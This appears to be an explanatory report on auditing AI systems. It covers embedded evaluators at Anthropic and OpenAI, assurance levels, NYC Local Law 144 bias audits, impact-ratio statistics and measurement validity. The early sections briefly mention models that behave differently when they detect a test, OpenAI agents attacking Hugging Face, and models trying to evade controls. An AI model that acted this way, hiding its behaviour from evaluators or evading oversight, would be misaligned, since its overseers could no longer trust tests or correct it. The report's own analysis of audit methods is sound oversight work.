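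Cen and Alur think that auditors often do not need access to the whole training process, and that a test tailored to the details of one system is hard to use on many others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues the opposite for the most advanced models. The group argues that testing only the final version could not have caught incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

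The two positions concern different claims. An auditor with black-box access may be able to test whether a hiring model rates men and women differently, but cannot establish that a company's unreleased models have never tried to evade its controls. White-box access to one model would not be enough either, because the answer also depends on how staff monitor the models and respond to warnings.

### Records and staff

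Internal records let an auditor compare a company's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The public statement was accurate, but it left out how close the figure was to two.

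Staff can explain why a record contains what it does and tell auditors which records to request. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But staff can be mistaken or afraid to speak, and neither they nor the records can rule out deception by a company that hides documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

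### Four levels of assurance

Auditors' access varies widely, so a reader needs to know how much confidence each audit justifies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests, some internal information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
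| AAL-2: moderate | Months; grey-box tests, internal records, interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years; all models, staff and decisions | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; as AAL-3, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks | Several million dollars a year |

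At AAL-1, auditors could conclude that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. This lets them catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they could still miss a model the company kept secret.

Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would be by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of how a company uses all its computing power, so that it cannot train a large model in secret. AAL-4 would also need tamper-evident records and hardware that produces proof of what it has run, to a standard that rival countries could rely on in a treaty. If large investments started soon, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early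 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain.

The levels describe confidence in a finding, not the quality of a company's safety work. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that the work is poor.

### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Most of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend.

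The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms at length. Details of the OpenAI pilots come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

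| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could secretly undermine controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, selected tests and safety documents |
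| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model design | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic also uses the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

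The largest difference is in access to staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees the company approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The team can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm.

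In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Von Arx told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise but is still worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up.

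Auditors with generous access cannot always show the public their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, contained its first detailed findings from Anthropic's offices. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The October terms limited redactions to narrow categories, whereas for this report Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on missing evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

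A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a reply dated 4 December that the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. She declined to give it even to the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Redaction was a smaller problem in an earlier exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two exercises covered different subjects, which may explain the contrast, because evidence about the speed of research is especially useful to competitors.

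Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners. Until a law gives evaluators a right of entry, they will have to judge how far they can press a company that can end their access.

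### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute over contact with METR shows how hard it can be for staff to know what they may tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

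All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

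The public accounts are not enough to determine who is right without the messages themselves, the policies in force at the time and the permissions each researcher had. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. Either way, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may say less in interviews. OpenAI's list of approved employees could reassure the people on it but make everyone else more cautious. An auditor can ask the company to put in writing what staff may disclose, and can report how many people declined to talk.

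### Why findings expire

Even a finding based on full access describes a system only as it was during the audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that alter its behaviour while the model stays the same. A company might rewrite the model's instructions, relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model. Hiring software that passed a paired test in March could fail it in April after the employer changed the prompt.

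A version record must cover all these parts to show whether a finding still applies. Auditors also need to confirm that the version they tested is the one in use. At AAL-2, they would do this by comparing statistical patterns in the two versions' outputs.

The same principle applies to documents. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it issued one review of the original text and another that accounted for planned changes. It listed the differences between the reviews and promised a further update if the published text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

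Brundage and colleagues want the frequency of repeat audits to match how quickly the things being audited change. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor filters, tools and outputs for changes, and alert auditors when a change might invalidate a finding.

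Paired tests are easy to repeat because the auditor can reuse the applications. In the worked example, each estimate has a standard error of 0.014 points, so if the errors in two runs are independent, a change of less than about 0.04 points could be due to chance. To stop developers from tuning a model to the test, the auditor should keep some applications secret and add new ones each time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

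A version record does not capture changes in the people a system is used on. Amsterdam's live pilot showed that auditors need to repeat their tests on recent cases at regular intervals, even if nobody has changed the software.

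## Measuring unequal outcomes in a bias audit

An auditor working under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 counts how often a hiring tool selected real applicants from each group, rather than running a paired test. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool if its latest bias audit is more than a year old.

### What the auditor calculates

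The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the method. The auditor sorts applicants by sex, by seven racial and ethnic categories, and by the 14 combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The method does not cover age or disability.

A group's selection rate is the number of its members the tool selected divided by the number who applied. If 40 of 100 Hispanic women who apply get an interview, their rate is 40 percent. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, which has a ratio of 1. The auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined.

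Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The employer must publish the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 meets this requirement as fully as one that publishes 1.

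The city took its categories from the EEO-1 report, in which large US employers tell the federal government their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) proposed abolishing the report in July. It voted 2–1 to end the requirement on 8 December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city may now have to write the categories into its own rule.

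### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

People often treat a ratio of 0.8 as the pass mark. The figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", a disproportionate effect on the group's job prospects.

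The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

This threshold does not appear in the city's rule, although *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the city's law as relying on it without enforcing it. The confusion is understandable, because DCWP describes its calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines.

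The guidelines may soon disappear. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the federal government on the law, called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves the underlying statute and private lawsuits in place. In July, National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027. Neither the opinion nor the planned rescission changes the city's calculation.

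### How much of a ratio could be chance

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for B is 0.75. If the tool had selected two more people from B, the ratio would have been 0.8.

The result therefore needs a confidence interval. Ratios cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so the usual method calculates the interval on a logarithmic scale and then converts it back. If the tool selects x of n people in one group and y of m in the other, the 95 percent interval for the logarithm of the ratio is:

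ln[(x/n) ÷ (y/m)] ± 1.96 × √(1/x − 1/n + 1/y − 1/m)

In the example, ln(0.75) is −0.288 and the square root of (1/30 − 1/100 + 1/200 − 1/500) is 0.162. The interval runs from −0.606 to 0.030, or ratios of about 0.55 to 1.03. The data are consistent with a tool that selects people from B at little more than half the rate of people from A, and also with one that selects both groups at the same rate. An auditor can report a gap in this round of hiring but cannot rule out chance as the explanation.

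With ten times as many people in every category, the ratio is still 0.75 but the interval narrows to about 0.68 to 0.83. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the interval excludes 1. The interval still includes 0.8, so the auditor cannot be confident that the tool's long-run ratio is below four-fifths. Reaching that confidence would take about 25 times the original numbers, or 15,000 applicants.

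Even when an audit covers every applicant, it needs a confidence interval if its results are used to estimate how the tool will treat next year's applicants, because this year's applicants are then a sample. No interval is needed if the audit only describes what happened to this year's applicants.

The city's rule does not require an interval, but one of its own examples shows why readers need one. In that example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women and 215 of 412 White men, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.79. The formula gives an interval of about 0.44 to 1.40, which is itself rough because the formula works poorly with such small numbers. If the tool had selected one more of the women, the ratio would have been 0.90.

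Comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate adds another distortion, since a group can have the highest rate by luck. If a tool selects 40 percent of applicants regardless of their group, and an audit has 100 people in each of the 14 combined categories, the highest rate would typically be about 48 percent and the lowest about 32 percent by chance alone, a ratio of roughly two-thirds. An auditor can allow for this by testing for differences across all the groups together before singling out the lowest ratio.

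The rule refers to statistics only once, where it requires auditors to use data from the tool's real use unless there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, in which case they may use test data. Cen and Alur point out that key elements of this requirement are unclear. The phrase is also awkward because significance is a property of a result, not of an audit. An audit that finds equal rates among a million applicants has no significant gap to report, but it is far more informative than one that finds a significant gap among 50. A clearer rule would state the smallest gap an audit must be able to detect. Lam and colleagues, who carry out these audits, go further than the city by including uncertainty and significance calculations in their own criteria.

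### Whose applications the auditor counts

An auditor may pool data from different employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the employer in the first example, with a ratio of 0.75, pools its data with a larger employer that selected 2,000 of 5,000 people in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. Together they selected 40 percent of group A and 39.1 percent of group B, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.98.

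Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. Suppose one employer selects half of the applicants from each group and another selects a tenth. If 400 people from group A apply to the first and 100 to the second, while 20 people from group B apply to the first and 80 to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42 and 18 percent. The ratio is 0.43 only because a larger share of group B applied to the more selective employer. Auditors can avoid both errors by calculating a ratio for each employer before combining the ratios.

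The rule does not require the applicants to be New Yorkers either. The population figures in some published audits lead Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing firm Eticas.ai, to suspect that the data came from elsewhere. They recommend using only hiring data from the past 12 months that is relevant to the city.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios but reports how many there are, and may not guess the missing answers from names or other details. In the city's example, the ratios leave out 250 people, or about 9 percent.

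The effect can be large if the people who do not answer differ from those who do. The first example could also include 60 applicants of unknown group, 20 of whom the tool selected. If those 20 all belonged to A and the 40 rejected applicants to B, B's selection rate would be 0.51 times A's. If the reverse were true, it would be 1.13 times A's. Neither extreme is likely. The city requires publication of only the number of applicants in the unknown group, but readers could work out these limits if those applicants' outcomes were published too.

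An auditor may leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino argue that this excludes people the law is supposed to protect. In census figures for New York, men of two or more races make up 1.57 percent of the population and women of two or more races 1.83 percent, together more than 230,000 people. American Indian and Alaska Native men and women make up 0.11 percent each.

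The exclusion is optional, and an auditor who uses it must justify it and publish the group's size and rate. Readers can then calculate the ratio themselves, so the exclusion is less complete than the criticism suggests. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small, since 2 percent of 1,000 applicants is 20 people and 2 percent of a million is 20,000. Publishing every ratio with its interval would show which ones are unreliable without excluding any group.

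Merging small groups makes an estimate more precise but can hide differences within the merged group. Suppose a tool selects half of all Black men and White women but only 30 percent of Black women and White men, and the four groups are the same size. The selection rate is then 40 percent for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants alike. The lowest rate is 0.6 times the highest only when the audit compares groups defined by both race and sex, which is a good reason for the city to require that comparison. A single official category can also hide differences, such as "Asian", which covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin.

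### Which stage of hiring counts

Suppose interviewers hire 20 of the 200 people the tool selected from group A and 6 of the 30 from group B. At the interview stage, B's ratio is still 0.75. But the employer has hired 4 percent of A's applicants and 6 percent of B's, so at the hiring stage A has the lower ratio, 0.67. An auditor of the tool and an auditor of the whole process would correctly report opposite disparities.

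Small gaps can also compound across stages. If group B's selection rate is 0.9 times group A's at each of three stages, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The process as a whole then falls below the four-fifths threshold, even though each stage is above it.

Cen and Alur note that the city's rule leaves unclear whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or part of it. Lam and colleagues ask the auditee to justify the outcome it counts as selection, and the auditor then judges whether interviews or job offers are more appropriate. Reporting both would be more useful, because the interview figure shows where the software contributes to a disparity and the job offer figure shows what applicants experience.

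Some effects occur before the stages an audit can measure. If an advertisement discourages most people in a group from applying, those people never enter the calculation. The few who do apply may be unusually well qualified and give the employer an excellent ratio.

### What the median hides

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the groups at one point, the middle of the ranking. In a ranking of 20 applicants, for example, ten might come from group A and ten from group B, with members of A in places 1 to 5 and 16 to 20 and members of B in places 6 to 15.

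| The employer interviews | From A | From B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 for B |
| The top 10, all above the median | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1 for both |
| The top 15 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.5 for A |

The published ratio would be 1, although an employer with five interview places would interview nobody from B. Employers often have far more applicants than places, so the top of the ranking usually matters most. Lam and colleagues give the example of software that lists candidates over several pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview.

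In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) tested the median measure on real data. They worked at Holistic AI, another auditing firm. A recruitment company gave them scores from 0 to 100 that ten models had produced for 77,460 candidates. The company selected everyone who scored above 50, so the researchers could compare the ratio at the median with the ratio at that cut-off.

They examined sex and ethnicity for each model, making 20 combinations. In four, the ratio fell below 0.8 for some group at either the median or the real cut-off, but not both. Using the median hid a disparity in three of these and exaggerated one in the fourth. With one model, for example, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the real cut-off. The two measures agreed in the other 16, so the median is often adequate, but an auditor cannot tell whether it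 is in a given case without also checking the real cut-off.

The city's first draft would have compared average scores, which was a worse measure. The ratio of average scores stayed above 0.8 for every group in all four disputed cases. That ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Average scores of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.8, but adding 100 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.93 without changing anyone's rank.

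Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. The first is the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the second is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For candidates of two or more ethnicities in the example above, the average was 0.83, so it too failed to reveal the disparity at the cut-off the company used. The second measure was 0.65, which did indicate a problem. Both calculations weighted all cut-offs equally, including ones no employer would choose, but the formulas allow an auditor to give likely cut-offs more weight.

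The researchers recommend using the real cut-off where there is one. Where employers choose their own, an auditor could publish the ratios for the top 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent. This would also help with tools that use a coarse scale. If more than half of all applicants get the highest score, that score is the median, so nobody scores above it and the city's ratio becomes zero divided by zero.

### Equal selection, equal errors and calibration

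Even a precise impact ratio, calculated at the right stage, measures only whether the groups get through at the same rate. It does not show whether the tool selected the right people. One commenter in New York City's consultation objected that the audit equates bias with differences between groups and does not test whether the scores are valid.

Two other common measures depend on who is suitable for the job. Equal error rates mean the tool makes each type of mistake at the same rate in each group. Calibration means a score has the same meaning in each group, so if 70 percent of the people in A who score 70 would do the job well, so would 70 percent of the people in B who score 70. For a tool that only selects or rejects, a similar check is whether the same share of the people selected from each group is suitable.

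Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 applicants in A and 30 in B are suitable. The tool accepts 80 percent of suitable people and 20 percent of unsuitable people in both groups. It therefore selects 50 people from A (40 suitable and 10 unsuitable) and 38 from B (24 suitable and 14 unsuitable).

| Question | Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the groups get through equally often? | Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
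| How often does the tool reject suitable people? | Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| How often does it accept unsuitable people? | Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Does being selected mean the same thing? | Share of selected people who are suitable | 80% | 63% |

The tool passes the error-rate test, but its impact ratio is 0.76 and its selections from group B are less reliable. Better programming may reduce this conflict between measures but usually cannot remove it. If p is the suitable share of a group, t the share of suitable people accepted and f the share of unsuitable people accepted, then the share of selected people who are suitable is pt ÷ [pt + (1 − p)f]. When t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, that share must differ too, unless the tool never accepts an unsuitable person.

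Equalising the selection rates would leave a different disparity. To select 50 people from B, the employer would have to accept at least 20 of its 70 unsuitable applicants, or 29 percent, compared with 20 percent in A. Measures also conflicted for Amsterdam's fraud model.

The choice of measure therefore depends on which mistake matters most. Suitable applicants have most reason to care about wrongful rejection, while an employer comparing candidates needs scores that mean the same thing for everyone. Equal selection rates are most useful when people doubt the definition of suitability itself. If managers give members of group B lower performance ratings for the same work, the true number of suitable people in B may be 50 rather than the 30 counted in the example, and a tool with equal error rates on those ratings would reproduce the managers' bias.

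The impact ratio is also practical, as both groups of auditors point out, because it can be calculated without knowing which applicants were truly suitable. Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed. Checking a random sample of those people would help, as it would with unflagged benefit claims, and so would a work test that assessors mark without knowing the applicants' group.

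### What a disparity proves

Under Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, a low impact ratio can begin a case but does not decide it. The Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps for claims about unequal effects. First, the person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. The impact ratio is evidence only for the first step, and it does not identify the cause of the disparity. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how these requirements may apply to AI tools.

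A test of physical strength for firefighters, for example, might select far fewer women than men and still be lawful if the job requires that strength and no milder test works as well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The employer lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

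The Office of Legal Counsel now argues for a narrower reading, in which unequal effects matter only when they point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It worries that employers will otherwise choose people by race to improve their figures. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An employer with a poor ratio therefore has good reason to look for a faulty question or an irrelevant requirement before adjusting anyone's result.

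Serious harm can also occur when the ratio is above 0.8. If a tool accepts 95 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, the ratio is 0.84, but the tool rejects people from B four times as often. If it accepts 40 percent of A and 34 percent of B, the ratio is 0.85, but among 50,000 applicants from B, 3,000 fewer are accepted than would be at A's rate. The tool might also meet the four-fifths rule by selecting unsuitable people from B and rejecting suitable ones. An auditor would have to compare the selections with evidence of how well people can do the job to detect this.

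## Testing whether an assessment or audit method is valid and reliable

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio correctly, allow for sampling error and still not know whether a hiring tool is fair. The method lacks construct validity if the ratio captures too little of what people mean by fairness, and it lacks reliability if another auditor would get a different ratio from the same records. Researchers can test a method for both before anyone relies on it.

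### From a concept to a number

Nobody can observe fairness directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that people have to infer such concepts from what they can observe, and should state and test the assumptions behind each inference. They take their methods from psychology, education and political science, where researchers have long measured concepts such as intelligence and ideology.

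Even a simple measure like monthly income depends on assumptions. In the UK, the Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages a claimant received in each one-month period, counted from the date they applied. Someone with a monthly salary of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then receive too little benefit. The addition was correct, but the designers had assumed that each period would contain one payday. They could have caught the error by moving the start date and checking whether the same person's calculated income changed.

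*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides the measurement of generative AI into levels that also suit a benefits system. For the claim "this benefits system treats claimants fairly", the background concept is everything people might mean by fair treatment, including who gets investigated, how officials behave and whether anyone can appeal. The assessors then choose an explicit definition. They might decide that honest claimants should face about the same risk of investigation whatever their citizenship, sex or family situation, and that an investigation should not cost them any money. They apply the definition using instruments, such as case logs, repeat investigations and rules for combining the results. The numbers these instruments produce are the measurements.

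Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often design a measurement instrument for a broad concept without first defining the concept precisely. For example, two popular tests for stereotypes in language models relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one.

A separate definition also lets people without technical training take part. Claimants can object, without reading any code, that the definition above ignores what investigators do in someone's home.

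### Checking the claim of fair treatment

Jacobs and Wallach describe several checks on a measurement, beginning with whether the results look plausible. In New York City, software that rated teachers by their pupils' test results gave a respected teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year. A benefits measure would be just as suspect if the gap between two groups doubled in a month when neither the system nor the applicants had changed.

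To check content validity, assessors compare the measure with the definition. Amsterdam divided the number of wrongful flags in each group by all the applicants in that group, which gave a gap of 4 percentage points between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants for the original model. But the definition above concerns people with nothing to hide, so the assessors should divide by the number of applications that did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports also calculated this figure and found that the model flagged 43.88 percent of such applications from non-Dutch people and 25.86 percent of those from Dutch people, a gap of 18 points.

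Both figures depend on how staff labelled the cases, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. The published percentages imply that staff considered about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. If staff were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags the city counted as correct were wrongful, and the gap on the city's own measure was larger than it appeared.

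A related but independent measure could expose this kind of error. New reviewers could relabel a random sample of files without seeing the names and nationalities. If the new labels produced a similar gap, the original measure would have some convergent validity, meaning it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing. Comparing two measures that use the same labels would not help, because both would contain the same bias. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also count arrests as crimes, even though police arrest some innocent people and never catch some offenders.

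Assessors also need to check for discriminant validity, which means ruling out that they are measuring something else. If a city used the number of complaints as a sign of unfair treatment, it could appear fairest to the people it treats worst, because people who speak little Dutch or fear the authorities may complain less. A similar mistake affected software that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care, which predicted patients' future costs as a substitute for their needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally ill White patients. In one such system, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black.

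A valid measure should also predict later outcomes that did not go into it. If a system passes a fairness test, the groups it compares should later have similar shares of successful appeals. Amsterdam's test on past applications predicted poorly, since the live pilot contradicted it.

Assessors can also test the method on a case where they already know the answer, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. If the method rated the tax authority's treatment of the parents as fair, it would need to be fixed before anyone applied it to a new system.

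The last check is to see what happens once people use the measure. When Amsterdam reweighted its training data to narrow the gap between nationalities, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. If a city judges its investigators by how many of their investigations are wrongful, they have a reason to record more of them as justified. In US schools, teacher scores encouraged staff to teach to the test.

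Jacobs and Wallach see validity as a matter of degree, so a method can do well on some of these checks and badly on others. Wallach and colleagues add that assessors must repeat the checks in each new setting. Evidence about Amsterdam's model would not be enough for Rotterdam's, because the two cities used their models on different people.

Checks of validity and reliability cannot settle which definition of fairness is right. Critics of COMPAS showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute was about values, and that putting it in mathematical terms made it harder for defendants to take part.

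### How often two auditors agree

Suppose two auditors independently read 100 files on fraud investigations and pass each file that records an adequate reason for the investigation.

| | Second auditor passes | Second auditor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First auditor fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two auditors agree on 90 files, but they would often agree even if they chose which files to pass at random, because each passes 90 percent of them. The chance that both pass a file would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the chance that both fail it would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so they would agree 82 percent of the time.

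Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, it is the agreement beyond chance that two raters achieved, divided by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, the result that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives for its own 100-item example. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the table, the second auditor failed only half of the files that the first auditor failed, which is why 0.44 is a fairer summary than 90 percent. Whether a bad file gets caught depends heavily on who reads it.

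The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 files, the 95 percent confidence interval for this kappa runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8.

Kappa can be misleading when almost everything passes. In *CAPRA* (2026), a test of AI feedback on software design reports, two reviewers judged the tone and format of ten pieces of feedback. One passed all ten and the other passed nine. They agreed 90 percent of the time, but kappa was zero because reviewers with those pass rates would be expected to agree that often by chance. In four other categories, both reviewers passed everything, so kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero).

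Some researchers therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to lopsided results. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives both statistics. For the two auditors above, AC1 would be 0.88, twice the kappa. Both numbers are correct, but AC1 doesn't show how often the auditors disagree about failures. Publishing the whole table or choosing a sample with enough bad files avoids this problem.

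When a scale has several grades, researchers must also decide how much small disagreements should count. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven ways of governing AI on a four-point scale. They gave the same rating to five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.53 if every disagreement counted equally, 0.63 if larger disagreements counted proportionately more, and 0.74 if the penalty grew with the square of the difference. The raters had committed to the last method in advance, so they did not choose it after seeing that it gave the highest figure. With only seven items, changing one rating would have moved that figure by about 0.13.

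Agreement tests are most useful when they lead to better criteria. In the geospatial study, much of the disagreement was over the boundary between levels 2 and 3. One rater gave level 3 to any model that came with an installable package and a demonstration, while the other put some of these at level 2. The raters clarified the rule before grading the remaining models. Reuel and colleagues reported that, of 390 pairs of scores on their four-point scale, 85 percent were identical and 96 percent differed by at most one point.

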